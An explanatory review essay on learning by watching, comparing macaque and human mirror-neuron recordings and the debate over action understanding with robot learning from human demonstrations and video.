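# Mirror neurons, learning by watching, and machine learning from demonstration

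## Background: learning by watching in people and in machines

Observational learning is any lasting change in what someone knows or can do that comes from watching someone else. For example, a person who has never cracked an egg might watch a friend tap one on the rim of a bowl, push both thumbs into the crack and pull the halves apart. If the person then cracks an egg better than they would have without watching, and the improvement lasts, they have learned by observation. The definition doesn't specify what they learned. It may have been a way of moving the thumbs, or only the fact that an egg opens when you knock it on something hard.

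Psychologists have studied learning by watching for more than a century. Mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees the same act, have been a candidate explanation for part of it since the 1990s. Engineers train robots on recordings of people performing tasks, and they often cite human learning by watching as a reason to expect this to work.

### Copying the movement and copying the result

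Imitation, in the sense most researchers now use, means copying the form of another's movements. Heyes, in *Imitation* (2021), specifies that parts of the observer's body must move relative to one another as the demonstrator's did, and must do so because the observer saw the demonstrator. Emulation means reproducing the result by whatever movements. Someone who watches a friend crack an egg and then cracks one with different movements, such as by using the back of a knife, has emulated the friend without imitating them.

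It is hard to tell from a single attempt which of the two has happened, since there may be only one practical way to open an egg. The standard check is a two-action test. Some watchers see the friend use one hand, others see the friend use two, and the experimenter checks whether each group tends to use the method it saw. In a weaker check, the ghost control, a comparison group sees the egg come apart with nobody touching it. Heyes ranks it lower because a person's presence alone might make watchers more interested in the egg, and they could then match the person's grip by coincidence.

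The distinction matters because people can learn much practical skill from others without copying their movements. Heyes describes experiments, pioneered by Christine Caldwell, in which successive groups built towers from raw spaghetti. The towers improved as much when each group saw only the previous group's finished tower as when it watched that group build.

### The correspondence problem

Brass and Heyes open *Imitation* (2005) by asking whether you could learn to tango by telephone, and they answer that watching the steps would be much easier. That ease is puzzling because a watcher sees how another person moves but not which muscles produce the movement, yet the watcher's own brain has to send commands to muscles. The correspondence problem is how to find which of one's own movements matches a movement seen from outside, perhaps made by a different body.

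When you copy a hand movement, you can watch your own thumbs and adjust them until they look like your friend's. This doesn't work for a raised eyebrow or a bow, because what you see while doing it looks nothing like what you see when someone else does it. On Heyes's account, emulation avoids this problem entirely, because you can see whether the yolk is in the bowl and keep trying until it is.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, give a formal version meant to cover animals and robots alike. They point out that even two similar bodies leave the match open. If a demonstrator facing you raises her left arm, you could raise your left arm, or you could raise your right and make a mirror image. Either is a perfectly good copy under some rule. Their rule has two parts: a set $\Phi$ of pairs of states (of body and surroundings) that count as matching, and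 a set $\Psi$ of pairs of action sequences that count as matching. Write $x$ for a state of the learner and $s$ for something the learner does, $y$ and $t$ for the demonstrator's. The two sets form a correspondence if

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \quad\Rightarrow\quad (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi,$$

where $xs$ is the state the learner reaches by doing $s$ from $x$. In words: start from matching states, do matching things, and you end in matching states. The learner then cuts the demonstration into $k$ steps and chooses its own steps so as to keep the total mismatch small:

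$$\sum_{i} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big).$$

The error measure $d$ matters most because it determines what counts as a correct copy. The learner mimics if $d$ ignores states, so that only the movements count, and emulates if $d$ ignores actions. With $k=1$, only the end result matters. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's chess example, a knight copying a queen's zig-zag can only approximate it, and the knight's path depends heavily on which measure the programmer picked.

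Under this scheme, emulation is a correspondence problem that leaves out the actions, whereas Heyes holds that emulation poses no such problem. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both sides would accept that matching movement to movement is the hard case. Researchers have proposed mirror neurons as a solution to that case.

### Two senses of "mirror neuron"

A mirror neuron is a neuron that changes its firing both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform a similar one. Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, trace the term to recordings from area F5 of the macaque brain, part of the premotor cortex in the frontal lobe. Later studies reported such cells in the inferior parietal lobule, further back, and in the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex. In this narrow sense, the term covers cells concerned with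 actions, in specific frontal and parietal areas known to help control movement. The finding was surprising because there was little reason to expect a motor area to respond to the sight of a hand while the monkey's own hand was still.

Researchers and popular writers also use "mirror neurons" loosely, for any cells active for both self and other, whether the shared thing is a grasp, a feeling of disgust or an idea. *Social cognitive neuroscience in the digital age* (2023), for example, places mirror neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, which lie along the midline of the brain, and links them to empathy and learning by observation.

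It would be surprising if mirror neurons in the loose sense did not exist. Someone who watches a friend crack an egg and thinks "I could do that" has recognised the friend's act and their own possible act as the same kind of thing, so something in the brain presumably responds to both. But those cells might represent only the general idea of cracking an egg, not the muscle movements involved. An explanation of how people learn *movements* by watching needs mirror neurons in the narrow sense, and this argument does not make those plausible.

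Even in the narrow sense, a mirror neuron need not respond to seen and performed actions in the same way, as Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) stress in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*. For example, a cell might fire most for lifting an object when the monkey itself acts, but most for twisting one when it watches someone else. That cell is still a mirror neuron, but it lacks a shared code, meaning a pattern of activity that represents an action in the same way whether the animal performs it or sees it.

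### What a machine learns from

The vocabulary on the machine side is smaller. An observation is what a robot's sensors deliver at a given moment, typically camera images plus the angles of its own joints. An action is the command it issues next. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the one to the other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, write it as

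$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, g,\, c_t).$$

Here the network, with adjustable weights $\theta$, predicts the action $a_t$ from the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$. It may also receive a goal $g$, such as a typed instruction or a picture of the finished state, and context $c_t$, such as an example of the task.

A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, used to train a model. It can be recorded by teleoperation or by filming a person. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot through the task while a computer logs the robot's observations and the operator's commands. Training a policy to reproduce those commands from the observations is called behaviour cloning. Wang and colleagues note that video of a person doing a task, such as cracking an egg, includes no robot commands, and that images alone do not fully determine the forces and contacts a robot needs to carry out the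 task. For example, a firm grip on an egg and a loose one can look identical until the shell breaks. Learning a policy from this kind of video is called imitation from observation.

The word "command" is also slightly misleading. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that in nearly all work of this type the policy outputs a target position, between 5 and 50 times a second. A fixed controller, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, converts the gap between the target and actual positions into motor torque. The nervous system's final command instead specifies how hard each muscle should pull. So a teleoperated log of egg-cracking typically contains the positions the operator requested, while the force on the shell depends on the controller's tuning.

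Video is worth using, despite containing less information, mainly because there is so much of it. According to The Robot Report (2026), data taken directly from a robot is of very high quality but slow to collect and not very diverse, while human video is abundant and diverse but difficult to apply. The robotics company Skild AI argues in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) that even a global workforce operating robots around the clock could not produce data on the scale that language models learn from.

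### The argument from people to machines

Work on robots that learn by watching usually draws a comparison with people. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for robots that learn from human video, and describes this ability as replicating how people and animals learn from each other. *Mirror Learning*, from the PLAI research group at the University of British Columbia, contrasts people and animals, who routinely learn by watching, with imitation learning systems, which still depend heavily on first-person or teleoperated data. Skild AI comes closest to making a full argument. The company writes that people learn to make tea by watching, not from a list of torques. They "internalize the intent" and map the actions onto their own bodies. It adds that the video machines need to do the same already exists.

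Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. People acquire skills by watching others.
2. They can do so because the brain maps a seen action onto the watcher's own motor system.
3. A model trained on demonstrations receives the same information and can do the same with it.
4. So human success at learning by watching is a reason to expect machine success.

Skild's own position is more qualified than step 3. It lists forces, torques and touch as signals that video lacks, and it also points to the embodiment gap (the differences in shape, movement, sensing and viewpoint between a human body and a robot). Its January 2026 method supplements the video with less than an hour of robot data. A 2026 NVIDIA post describes Skild's later S1 model as designed to pick up an unfamiliar task from one video with no change to its weights. The simple form of step 3 is still useful because it shows what the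 argument depends on.

People acquire a skill by watching only if the change in their behaviour lasts, results from the watching, and involves something new. Two-action tests check the second condition. On the third, *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (2020) points out that if children could only repeat acts they had already mastered, imitation would not have the standing it has in theories of child development. Someone who watches a task once and then fails six times before succeeding has learned by both watching and practising. For the argument to hold, the watching must account for a good share of the result.

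The claim about the motor system is an empirical claim about mechanism. Researchers do assert it, sometimes in passing. *Time-Frequency Analysis of Mu Rhythm Activity* (2017), for example, describes mirror neurons as the mechanism considered to link observation with execution and to drive imitative motor learning. For the claim to be true, the watcher's motor system would have to contain a shared code for the action, since cells that merely respond during both watching and acting could not indicate which movement to make. The code would also have to contribute to the learning. Activity that accompanies learning may be a by-product, so researchers have to disrupt it and see whether the learning suffers. They also have to explain how the mapping from seen to performed actions arose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on imitation says mirror neurons would "relocate rather than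 resolve" the correspondence problem, because one would still have to ask how a cell came to pair the sight of an opening mouth with the command to open one's own.

Step 3 makes two claims, one about information and one about ability. For the model to have "the same information" as the person at the kitchen counter, everything that person draws on must be in the training data or recoverable from it. The person draws on more than the picture, having handled fragile things before and knowing what a shell feels like under the thumb, and can also ask the friend to do it again more slowly. If a light press and a hard press produce the same frames, the model can't learn to distinguish them from those frames, however many it has, and needs some other source of information. The claim about ability requires the model to solve its own correspondence problem, usually for a body that resembles the demonstrator's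 much less than the watcher's does.

The conclusion is an argument by analogy, and it can be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that people can learn some skills from the visible part of a demonstration, together with whatever they bring to it themselves. This requires little beyond the first premise. The stronger claim, that a network trained on enough footage will learn what people learn by watching, also depends on the network having, or acquiring, some equivalent of what a person brings.

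Machines could still succeed even if the premise is false. A policy trained on teleoperation logs receives the demonstrator's commands, which a person watching never sees. It might do well for that reason alone, and not because it resembles people in any way.

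## What recordings of mirror neurons show

Researchers can test directly whether a watcher's motor system contains a shared code for seen and performed actions. They use a fine electrode to record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single cell, and compare the cell's firing when the animal acts and when it watches. Nearly all of these recordings come from macaques.

### The discovery in Parma

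In the early 1990s, physiologists at the University of Parma were studying area F5, where many cells fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something. Di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues reported in *Understanding motor events* (1992) that many of these cells also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter pick up or put down a piece of food.

Four years later, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) gave a fuller account in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. They recorded 532 F5 cells in two monkeys and classed 92 as mirror neurons. An experimenter grasped, placed and manipulated food and other objects in front of the monkey, then mimed the movements without an object or repeated them with pliers. The cells responded reliably only when a hand or mouth acted on an object. Later work found that long training with tools can produce mirror neurons that respond to tools, according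 to *Mirror Neurons* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The entry also reports that fewer cells respond to a filmed action than to a live one.

Gallese and colleagues compared the action that made a cell fire when the monkey saw it with the action that made the cell fire when the monkey performed it. In 29 cells (31.5%), which they called "strictly congruent", both the action and the grip matched, for instance a pinch between thumb and index finger in both cases. Another 56 (60.9%) were "broadly congruent", and seven showed no clear relation. In the paper's summary, they combine the strict and broad groups to report that 92% of mirror neurons match. That figure is generous, because 46 of the 56 broadly congruent cells fired for one kind of action when the monkey acted but for two or more when it watched. If a cell fires at the sight of both grasping and manipulating, its firing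 can't indicate which one the monkey is seeing.

The group also checked for simpler explanations. All 14 mirror neurons they tested in darkness still fired when the monkey grasped, so their firing did not depend on the monkey seeing its own hand. In separate sessions, the monkey's hand and mouth muscles showed no activity while it watched, which suggests that small movements were not causing the neurons to fire.

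When a monkey can see a whole action, it is hard to tell what a cell is responding to. In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) therefore hid the end of the action. The experimenter reached behind an opaque screen and either grasped an object or made the same motion with no object there. The monkey had seen beforehand whether there was an object. Of 37 mirror neurons, 19 responded to the hidden grasp, seven of them as strongly as when the grasp was in full view. In the paper's example cells, the response almost disappeared when there was no object behind the screen. The visible movement was the same in both cases, so the difference in firing came from what the monkey already knew about the scene.

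### Why a watching monkey does not move

If cells that help produce a grasp also fire when a monkey sees one, we might expect the monkey's hand to twitch. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) studied F5 cells whose fibres run down the pyramidal tract towards the spinal cord, the cells best placed to cause such a twitch. They identified these cells by stimulating the tract and detecting the spike that travelled back up to the cell.

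The researchers recorded 64 output cells in two monkeys. While the monkey watched an experimenter pinch a piece of food, 14 of the cells fired more and 17 stopped or nearly stopped firing. Fourteen of those 17 fired more than usual when the monkey itself grasped food. In one monkey, the researchers also recorded nine arm and hand muscles at the same time. The muscles could stay silent while the cells responded, and the proportions of cells responding each way barely changed when the researchers excluded cells from sessions with muscle activity.

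So activity related to a seen action leaves the cortex without producing movement. Kraskov and colleagues suggest that suppressing these cells removes some of the input that the spinal cord's motor neurons normally receive, which makes movement less likely. They call this speculation, and they didn't interfere with the cells to test it. F5's influence is also limited, because it supplies only about 4% of the frontal lobe's fibres to the spinal cord and its output cells have weak effects on the finger muscles. Kraskov and colleagues doubt that the suppression exists specifically to hold back imitation, because adult macaques have little capacity for imitating movements.

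Gallese and colleagues found no response to watching in any of 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, the area with the most direct control over muscles. But Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, cite later work in which 65 of 132 output cells in this area changed their firing both when the monkey acted and when it watched. Suppression also occurs in other cells. *Local and system mechanisms for action execution and observation* (2021) reports that one broad class of cells in its parietal and premotor recordings showed a balanced mix of increases and decreases in firing.

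A suppressed cell still counts as a mirror neuron, but its firing changes in opposite directions during watching and acting. Its firing therefore distinguishes the two, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually take "mirror" to mean.

### How few cells match

The Parma classification depended on whether a cell responded to an action at all. Pomper and colleagues object that this ignores how strongly the cell responded, since two actions can excite the same cell to very different degrees. Their monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted identical-looking objects, and also watched a person do the same. A coloured light showed which action was required. The researchers divided each action into 12 short periods and checked whether each of 177 mirror neurons fired differently for the three actions in each period.

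That gave 2,124 combinations of cell and period, and in 458 of them the cell's firing distinguished the seen actions. The strictest test for a shared code required the same firing rates for watching and acting, and 6% of the 458 passed, no more than chance would produce. A looser test required only that the same action produce the highest or lowest firing rate in both, and 18% passed. Pomper and colleagues also trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort patterns into categories) on the monkey's own actions, and in 14% of cases it could identify the seen actions better than chance. Both the 18% and the 14% were higher than chance would produce. About a fifth of the mirror neurons had a shared code at some moment, but only two or three cells, depending on the test, had one whenever they distinguished the seen actions.

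Pomper and colleagues also analyzed all 177 cells together. A classifier trained on the cells' activity during watching could identify the seen action perfectly at the moment the object reached its target position. A classifier trained on their activity during acting identified the seen action with at most 50 to 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. When the researchers selected, separately for each moment, only the cells that matched at that moment, its accuracy rose to as much as 80%, still below what the watching-trained classifier achieved with all the cells. The cells carried plenty of information about the seen action, but mostly in a different form from the one they used for acting.

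### How a population can share a code when its cells do not

Mismatched cells don't rule out a shared code, because whatever receives their signals receives many at once. Suppose two cells respond to two grips with these (invented) numbers of spikes per second:

| | Performed pinch | Performed whole-hand grip | Seen pinch | Seen whole-hand grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Cell B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
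| Total | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

Cell A fires more for the pinch when the monkey acts, but more for the whole-hand grip when it watches. Cell B has the reverse pattern. Anyone recording only one of these cells would class it as mismatched. But their combined firing is 14 for a pinch and 10 for a whole-hand grip, whether the monkey is acting or watching. Another cell that added the two would therefore have the same code for acting and watching.

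Such a code is easy to miss. Someone with data only on performed grips would sensibly rely on Cell A, which separates them best, and would then get both seen grips wrong. They would need data from both acting and watching to discover that they should use the total.

Real populations have hundreds of cells, so researchers treat each cell's firing rate as one axis of a space. The state of the population at any instant is a point in that space, and its activity during an action traces a path. Most of the variation usually lies along a few directions, which together form a subspace. In the example, the total is one such direction. Zhao and Schieber used this approach with three monkeys that reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects and watched a person do the same. For each millisecond, they found the subspace in which activity differed most between the objects, separately for acting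 and watching. The two subspaces mostly stayed distinct.

They could still partly align the two sets of paths using canonical correlation. This method finds one weighted sum of the cells for acting and another for watching that vary together as closely as possible. It is a more lenient test than the one in the table because the weights can differ between acting and watching. It can show that the four actions are related to one another in similar ways in both conditions. But a brain area receiving these signals would need to weight them differently depending on whether the monkey was acting or watching, so the code is not fully shared.

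### A code that follows the movement

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for a partly shared code, in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*. They recorded 433 premotor cells in two macaques, of which 285 were mirror neurons and 148 fired only when the monkey acted. The monkeys grasped a sphere, a cylinder, a ring and a small cube, using a different trained grip for each, and watched an experimenter do the same. Of the 240 mirror neurons with enough trials to analyse, 67 (28%) had a similar order of grips, from strongest to weakest response, when the monkey grasped and when it watched.

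Across the population of neurons, activity during watching partly overlapped with activity during acting. The ten main patterns of activity during watching accounted for 67% of the variation during watching and 27% during acting. The ten main patterns during acting accounted for 65% of the variation during acting and 33% during watching. A classifier trained on either condition could identify the grip in the other from about the middle of the movement until the end of the hold.

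This success depended on the 67 matching cells. When Chatzimichail and colleagues ran the classifier on raw firing rates from mismatched cells alone, it failed. After canonical correlation, it performed above chance on those cells, but worse than on the matching cells. So a population can in principle share a code even if none of its cells match, but in these recordings most of the sharing came from the minority that did.

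The study's main claim is that the activity follows the movement as it unfolds. Different cells carried information about the grip at different moments, and a classifier trained on one moment usually did poorly at distant ones. The researchers also used motion capture to track the wrist, thumb and index finger of the monkeys and the experimenter. They could predict the hand's position, speed and opening from the activity of the mirror neurons, and vice versa. A model fitted to data from a monkey watching a person's hand also worked for the monkey's own movements. A model fitted to the monkey's own movements did not work for watching, which suggests that acting involves activity that watching lacks.

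The cells that fired only when the monkey acted tracked its movements about as well as mirror neurons did. Firing was correlated with how long the movement took in 94% of these cells, compared with 93% of mirror neurons when the monkey acted and 79% when it watched. Premotor cells in general therefore seem to track the monkey's own movements. Mirror neurons differ in that their activity also follows someone else's movement.

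The design has a serious confound because each object always went with the same grip, so a pattern that appears to represent a pinch might instead represent the small cube. Chatzimichail and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that a definitive test would vary the grip on a single object, but they reply that their earlier analysis attributed much more of the activity during watching to movement than to the object. They also recorded the hand movements and the cells in separate sessions, so their models link the activity to the typical course of each grip, not to the exact movement on a given trial.

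These monkeys also acted in ordinary light and could see their own hands on the objects. Cells that responded to the sight of a hand on a cube would then seem to use the same code for acting and watching, even if they represented no movement command. Pomper and colleagues had their monkeys act in the dark, on objects that looked alike, and found much less sharing. The two studies differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if some of the sharing in the first study came from the monkeys seeing their own hands.

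Two other results fit that reading. *Shared population-level dynamics in monkey premotor cortex* (2021) found widely shared activity when monkeys steered a cursor and when they watched a partner steer it. The monkeys could see the cursor moving in both cases. In *Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements*, Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2021) found that the code in two other premotor areas was largely the same whether monkeys watched living or non-living things move, but differed from the code for the monkeys' own actions.

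The headline of Dolan's *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons* (2026) goes well beyond the evidence. In the article, Vassilis Raos, who co-wrote the Chatzimichail study, says the study identifies information present in the cells' activity but does not establish their causal role.

### Silencing cells in a model

Recordings alone can't show what would happen if a particular type of cell stopped working. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026), in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons*, studied this with a recurrent neural network, a model whose units feed signals back to one another. They constrained it to reproduce neural activity from three macaque brain areas during acting and watching: F5, the parietal area AIP, and F6, a premotor area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. They then silenced one type of unit at a time.

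Silencing the inhibitory units, which dampen the activity of other units, disrupted the whole network and made it harder to decode who was acting. Among the excitatory units, the non-mirror ones in F5 and F6 helped decode the monkey's own action, while mirror units in AIP mainly helped decode the other's action. If real brains work this way, the mirror neurons that matter most for representing someone else's action are in parietal cortex, not in F5, where the Parma group discovered them. Experiments in monkeys would need to test this prediction, because a different network could fit the same recordings and depend on different units.

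### Recordings in people

Recordings from single cells in people are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain. Mukamel and colleagues made the first direct observation of human mirror neurons in 2010, in neurosurgical patients. They found cells that were active both when patients performed grasps and facial expressions and when they watched them, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. These cells were in medial frontal and temporal regions, not in the human counterparts of F5 and the parietal areas where researchers found mirror neurons in monkeys. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about whether people have the same system as macaques.

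In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded much closer to the areas in question. Their two participants, JJ and RD, are tetraplegic and have grids of electrodes in the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain. On some trials the participants tried to lift, slide or rotate an object with the left or right hand, though they could not move. On others they only watched a video of such an action.

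| | Motor cortex | Superior parietal lobule |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 1,341 | 858 |
| Responded to intended actions | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Responded to observed actions | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Responded to both | about 6% | about 19% |
| Peak accuracy: classifier trained on intended actions, tested on observed | 48.6% | 81.9% |
| Peak accuracy: classifier trained on observed actions, tested on intended | 63.9% | 93.0% |

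The accuracies are for distinguishing lifting, sliding and rotating, where guessing would give 33%. The two areas responded about equally when participants tried to act, but the parietal area responded far more than the motor cortex when they watched. The parietal area also had something close to a shared code for the type of action, since a classifier trained on attempted actions worked well on watched ones, and vice versa. In the motor cortex the shared code was weak and asymmetric, and one of RD's two motor grids showed no sign of it.

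A "unit" here is often a cluster of neighbouring cells that the electrode couldn't separate. A cluster could respond to both conditions even if each cell in it responded to only one, and JJ's old implants yielded only nine isolated cells. In RD, however, isolated cells and clusters gave similar results. The participants also saw a video of the movement while trying to make it, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are. JJ therefore repeated the task with a still picture of a hand during the intention trials. The parietal code still transferred in both directions, but less strongly.

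Brain scans have long shown that the human motor cortex becomes active while people watch actions, and these recordings suggest why that needn't mean it has many mirror neurons. Bougou and colleagues also measured high-frequency electrical activity, which pools signals from a wider population of cells around each electrode, and found that every motor grid responded clearly to watching. Scans also pool signals from many cells, and they mainly reflect a region's input and internal processing rather than the spikes it sends out.

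The motor response may be weak partly because the participants were paralyzed and could not reproduce what they saw. The recordings came from only two people and a few small patches of cortex, so nobody can say how typical the proportions are. But the best human evidence so far for a shared code is for the kind of action, such as lifting rather than rotating. Bougou and colleagues interpret the parietal code as representing the concept of the action, independent of any specific movement. A watcher with only that code would still have to work out which movements to make.

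Their last experiment, with RD alone, tested whether the parietal response is automatic. RD received an instruction to attempt one action and then saw a video that might show a different one. The researchers could not decode the video's action from any area when he only had to follow the instruction, but when he only had to watch, they could decode it from the parietal area with 66.3% accuracy (guessing would give 25%). In a third version, he had to attempt the instructed action and then report what the video had shown. The researchers could then decode both actions from the parietal area, with 97.5% accuracy for the instructed one and 52.9% for the one in the video, but only the instructed one from the motor cortex.

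RD attempted an action while the same kind of video played in both versions of the task, with and without a question, so the video alone can't explain the difference. He may have ignored the video when he didn't need it. Bougou and colleagues think inattention isn't the whole explanation, because ignored features can usually still be decoded from parietal activity, and the actions in the video could not. Either way, RD's parietal cortex represented the action he saw only when he also had a reason to take it in.

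## Whether mirror neurons explain how we understand actions

The Parma group believed that mirror neurons let a monkey understand what others are doing. Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese gave the boldest version of this idea in 2001, writing that we understand an action because "the motor representation of that action is activated in our brain". On this view, when you watch a friend crack an egg, you know what your friend is doing because your brain starts up its own plan for cracking an egg. Hickok (2009) quotes their claim and disputes it in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*.

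Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues (2005) explain the reasoning in *Parietal Lobe*. A monkey knows from experience what its own grasp leads to. If seeing someone else's grasp activates the same cells as its own grasp does, the monkey can use that knowledge to recognise the other's goal.

The idea soon spread well beyond monkeys. *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, 2022) quotes one scholar's prediction that mirror neurons "will do for psychology what DNA did for biology", and another's complaint that no concept in neuroscience was more hyped. Annual papers on the subject peaked at 307 in 2013, according to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In 2015, Hickok and Gallese debated the theory on stage in New York (*Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons*, Quanta Magazine, 2024).

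The question is hard to answer partly because "action understanding" has no settled meaning. One early definition required only that an observer recognise that someone is acting, distinguish the action from similar ones and respond appropriately. Hickok points out that a person who sees a stranger flailing their arms and calls an ambulance could meet this definition without knowing what the flailing was for.

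In *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2019) distinguish three abilities that researchers have called action understanding. Action identification means recognizing what someone is doing from the configuration of their body, such as your friend pulling an eggshell apart with both thumbs. Goal identification means working out the immediate result they want, such as an open egg, which they could get by using the rim of a bowl or the back of a knife. Intention identification means working out the state of mind behind the action, such as wanting to bake a cake or to check whether the eggs have gone off. Thompson and colleagues found some evidence that mirror neurons contribute to identifying actions, but little that they contribute to identifying goals or intentions.

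### Recognising an action

If recognition depended on the watcher's own motor plan, people should struggle to recognise actions they can't perform. Hickok argues that someone who has never touched a saxophone can still tell when someone else is playing one. In a brain-scanning study by Buccino and colleagues (2004), which Hickok also cites, frontal areas thought to contain human mirror neurons responded when volunteers watched a person, a monkey or a dog biting. The same areas responded to a person mouthing speech and a monkey smacking its lips, but not to a dog barking. Hickok assumes, reasonably, that the volunteers could recognise barking without that response.

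Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia answered in 2010 that sight alone lets an observer label an action, while real understanding comes "from the inside", through the observer's own ability to do it. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (2014) objects that this changes the definition of understanding without adding an experimental result. A more modest claim, that motor experience adds detail to an understanding the observer already has by other means, would be testable. For example, a saxophonist might notice that a player is holding the instrument wrongly when a non-player would miss it, an idea Hickok credits to Mahon and Caramazza.

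Brain damage offers a more direct test, because it can take away the ability to perform an action. Patients with limb apraxia have trouble with skilled gestures or tools although they are not paralyzed. Hickok reviews several studies of such patients and of others with damage to one side of the brain. Negri and colleagues (2007) tested 37 patients and found that those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising mimed uses of objects (a correlation of 0.58), as the theory predicts. But some patients could recognise the mimes without being able to use the objects, and others could use the objects without being able to recognise the mimes. Pazzaglia and colleagues (2008) found severe problems with recognising gestures in 14 of 21 patients with apraxia and none in the other seven. In a third study, by Tessari and colleagues (2007), one of 22 patients used objects perfectly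 but scored only 20% on recognising actions.

The individual cases are stronger evidence than the correlations. Brain damage often affects neighbouring areas at once, so two abilities can decline together even if neither depends on the other. But if a patient who can no longer use a hammer still recognises hammering, recognising it can't require a working plan for doing it.

The same pattern appears in speech, which early papers on mirror neurons also tried to explain. People with Broca's aphasia have great difficulty speaking, usually after extensive damage to the left frontal lobe. Yet in a study Hickok cites, nine of them did as well as healthy people on a 236-item test of understanding spoken words. The motor system may still help when the sound is poor. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) find compelling evidence that the motor system is involved in telling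 speech sounds apart against background noise.

An obvious test in monkeys is to disable F5 and see whether the animal still recognises the actions it watches. Disabling F5 disrupts the monkey's own grasping, but as of 2009 Hickok knew of no report that it harmed recognition. Rizzolatti and Craighero had argued in 2004 that such an experiment was not feasible, partly because the monkey could use other mechanisms to recognise actions. If it can, F5 is not necessary for recognition. Hickok suggests that one such mechanism is the superior temporal sulcus, a region towards the side of the brain where cells respond to the sight of reaching, tearing and holding but don't appear to fire when the monkey itself acts. If that region can recognise an action on its own, F5 may simply receive the result.

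### Disrupting the premotor cortex

Patients may find new ways to recognise actions as they recover, so their successes don't settle how healthy people do it. *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation Demonstrates a Causal Role of Premotor Homunculus* (Michael, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore tested 20 healthy volunteers, using magnetic pulses to dampen the left premotor cortex for about 20 minutes. The pulses targeted the hand area in one session and the lip area in another. The volunteers then watched half-second videos of mimed hand actions, such as pouring, and mouth actions, such as licking. After each video, they chose between three pictures.

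The task had three versions. In the simplest, volunteers picked out a still frame from the video they had just seen. In the intermediate version, they chose the object that went with the action, such as a key for a turning hand outside a house. In the hardest, two objects fitted the action but only one fitted the setting, so the right answer for a turning hand at a workbench was a screwdriver, not a key.

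Volunteers were less accurate on hand actions after stimulation of the hand area than after stimulation of the lip area, and less accurate on mouth actions after stimulation of the lip area ($F(1,19)=6.98$, $p=0.016$). Each site served as the control for the other, so a general effect of stimulation, such as distraction, can't explain the result. Response times showed no such pattern, which suggests that the volunteers were not trading accuracy for speed.

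The premotor cortex therefore contributes to these tasks, but the effect of stimulating it did not differ significantly between the three versions. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, argues that this counts against the title of the original paper. All three versions require volunteers to perceive the movement, but only the harder two require anything more. If the premotor cortex helped volunteers understand goals, stimulating it should have impaired performance more on the harder versions.

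Michael, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *Unconvincing statistical and functional inferences*, reply that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially if the experiment was too small to detect one. They agree that the areas probably specialise in how the body moves, but see no reason why this processing shouldn't also feed into judgements about goals.

They are right about the statistics, and perceiving a movement presumably helps people identify its goal. Someone who can't tell a turning hand from a pouring hand can't use the difference to choose between a key and a teapot. But the eyes help in that way too, so this kind of help doesn't show that the premotor cortex is itself involved in identifying goals. To show that, the stimulation would have to impair the object tasks more than the still-frame task, and this experiment didn't find that. It also can't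 isolate the role of mirror neurons, because the pulses affect every kind of cell in the area. And the volunteers were watching mimed actions, to which the mirror neurons in the original Parma recordings mostly didn't respond.

### Identifying the immediate goal

Hickok also argues that a motor plan is unsuited to identifying a goal, because one movement can serve different goals and one goal can be reached by different movements. Someone tipping a bottle over a glass might be filling the glass or emptying the bottle. They could also fill the glass from a tap or by leaving it out in the rain. A cell tied to the tipping movement wouldn't respond when someone used the tap. A cell that responded to every way of filling a glass wouldn't represent a movement, so it could hardly show that we understand actions through our own movements.

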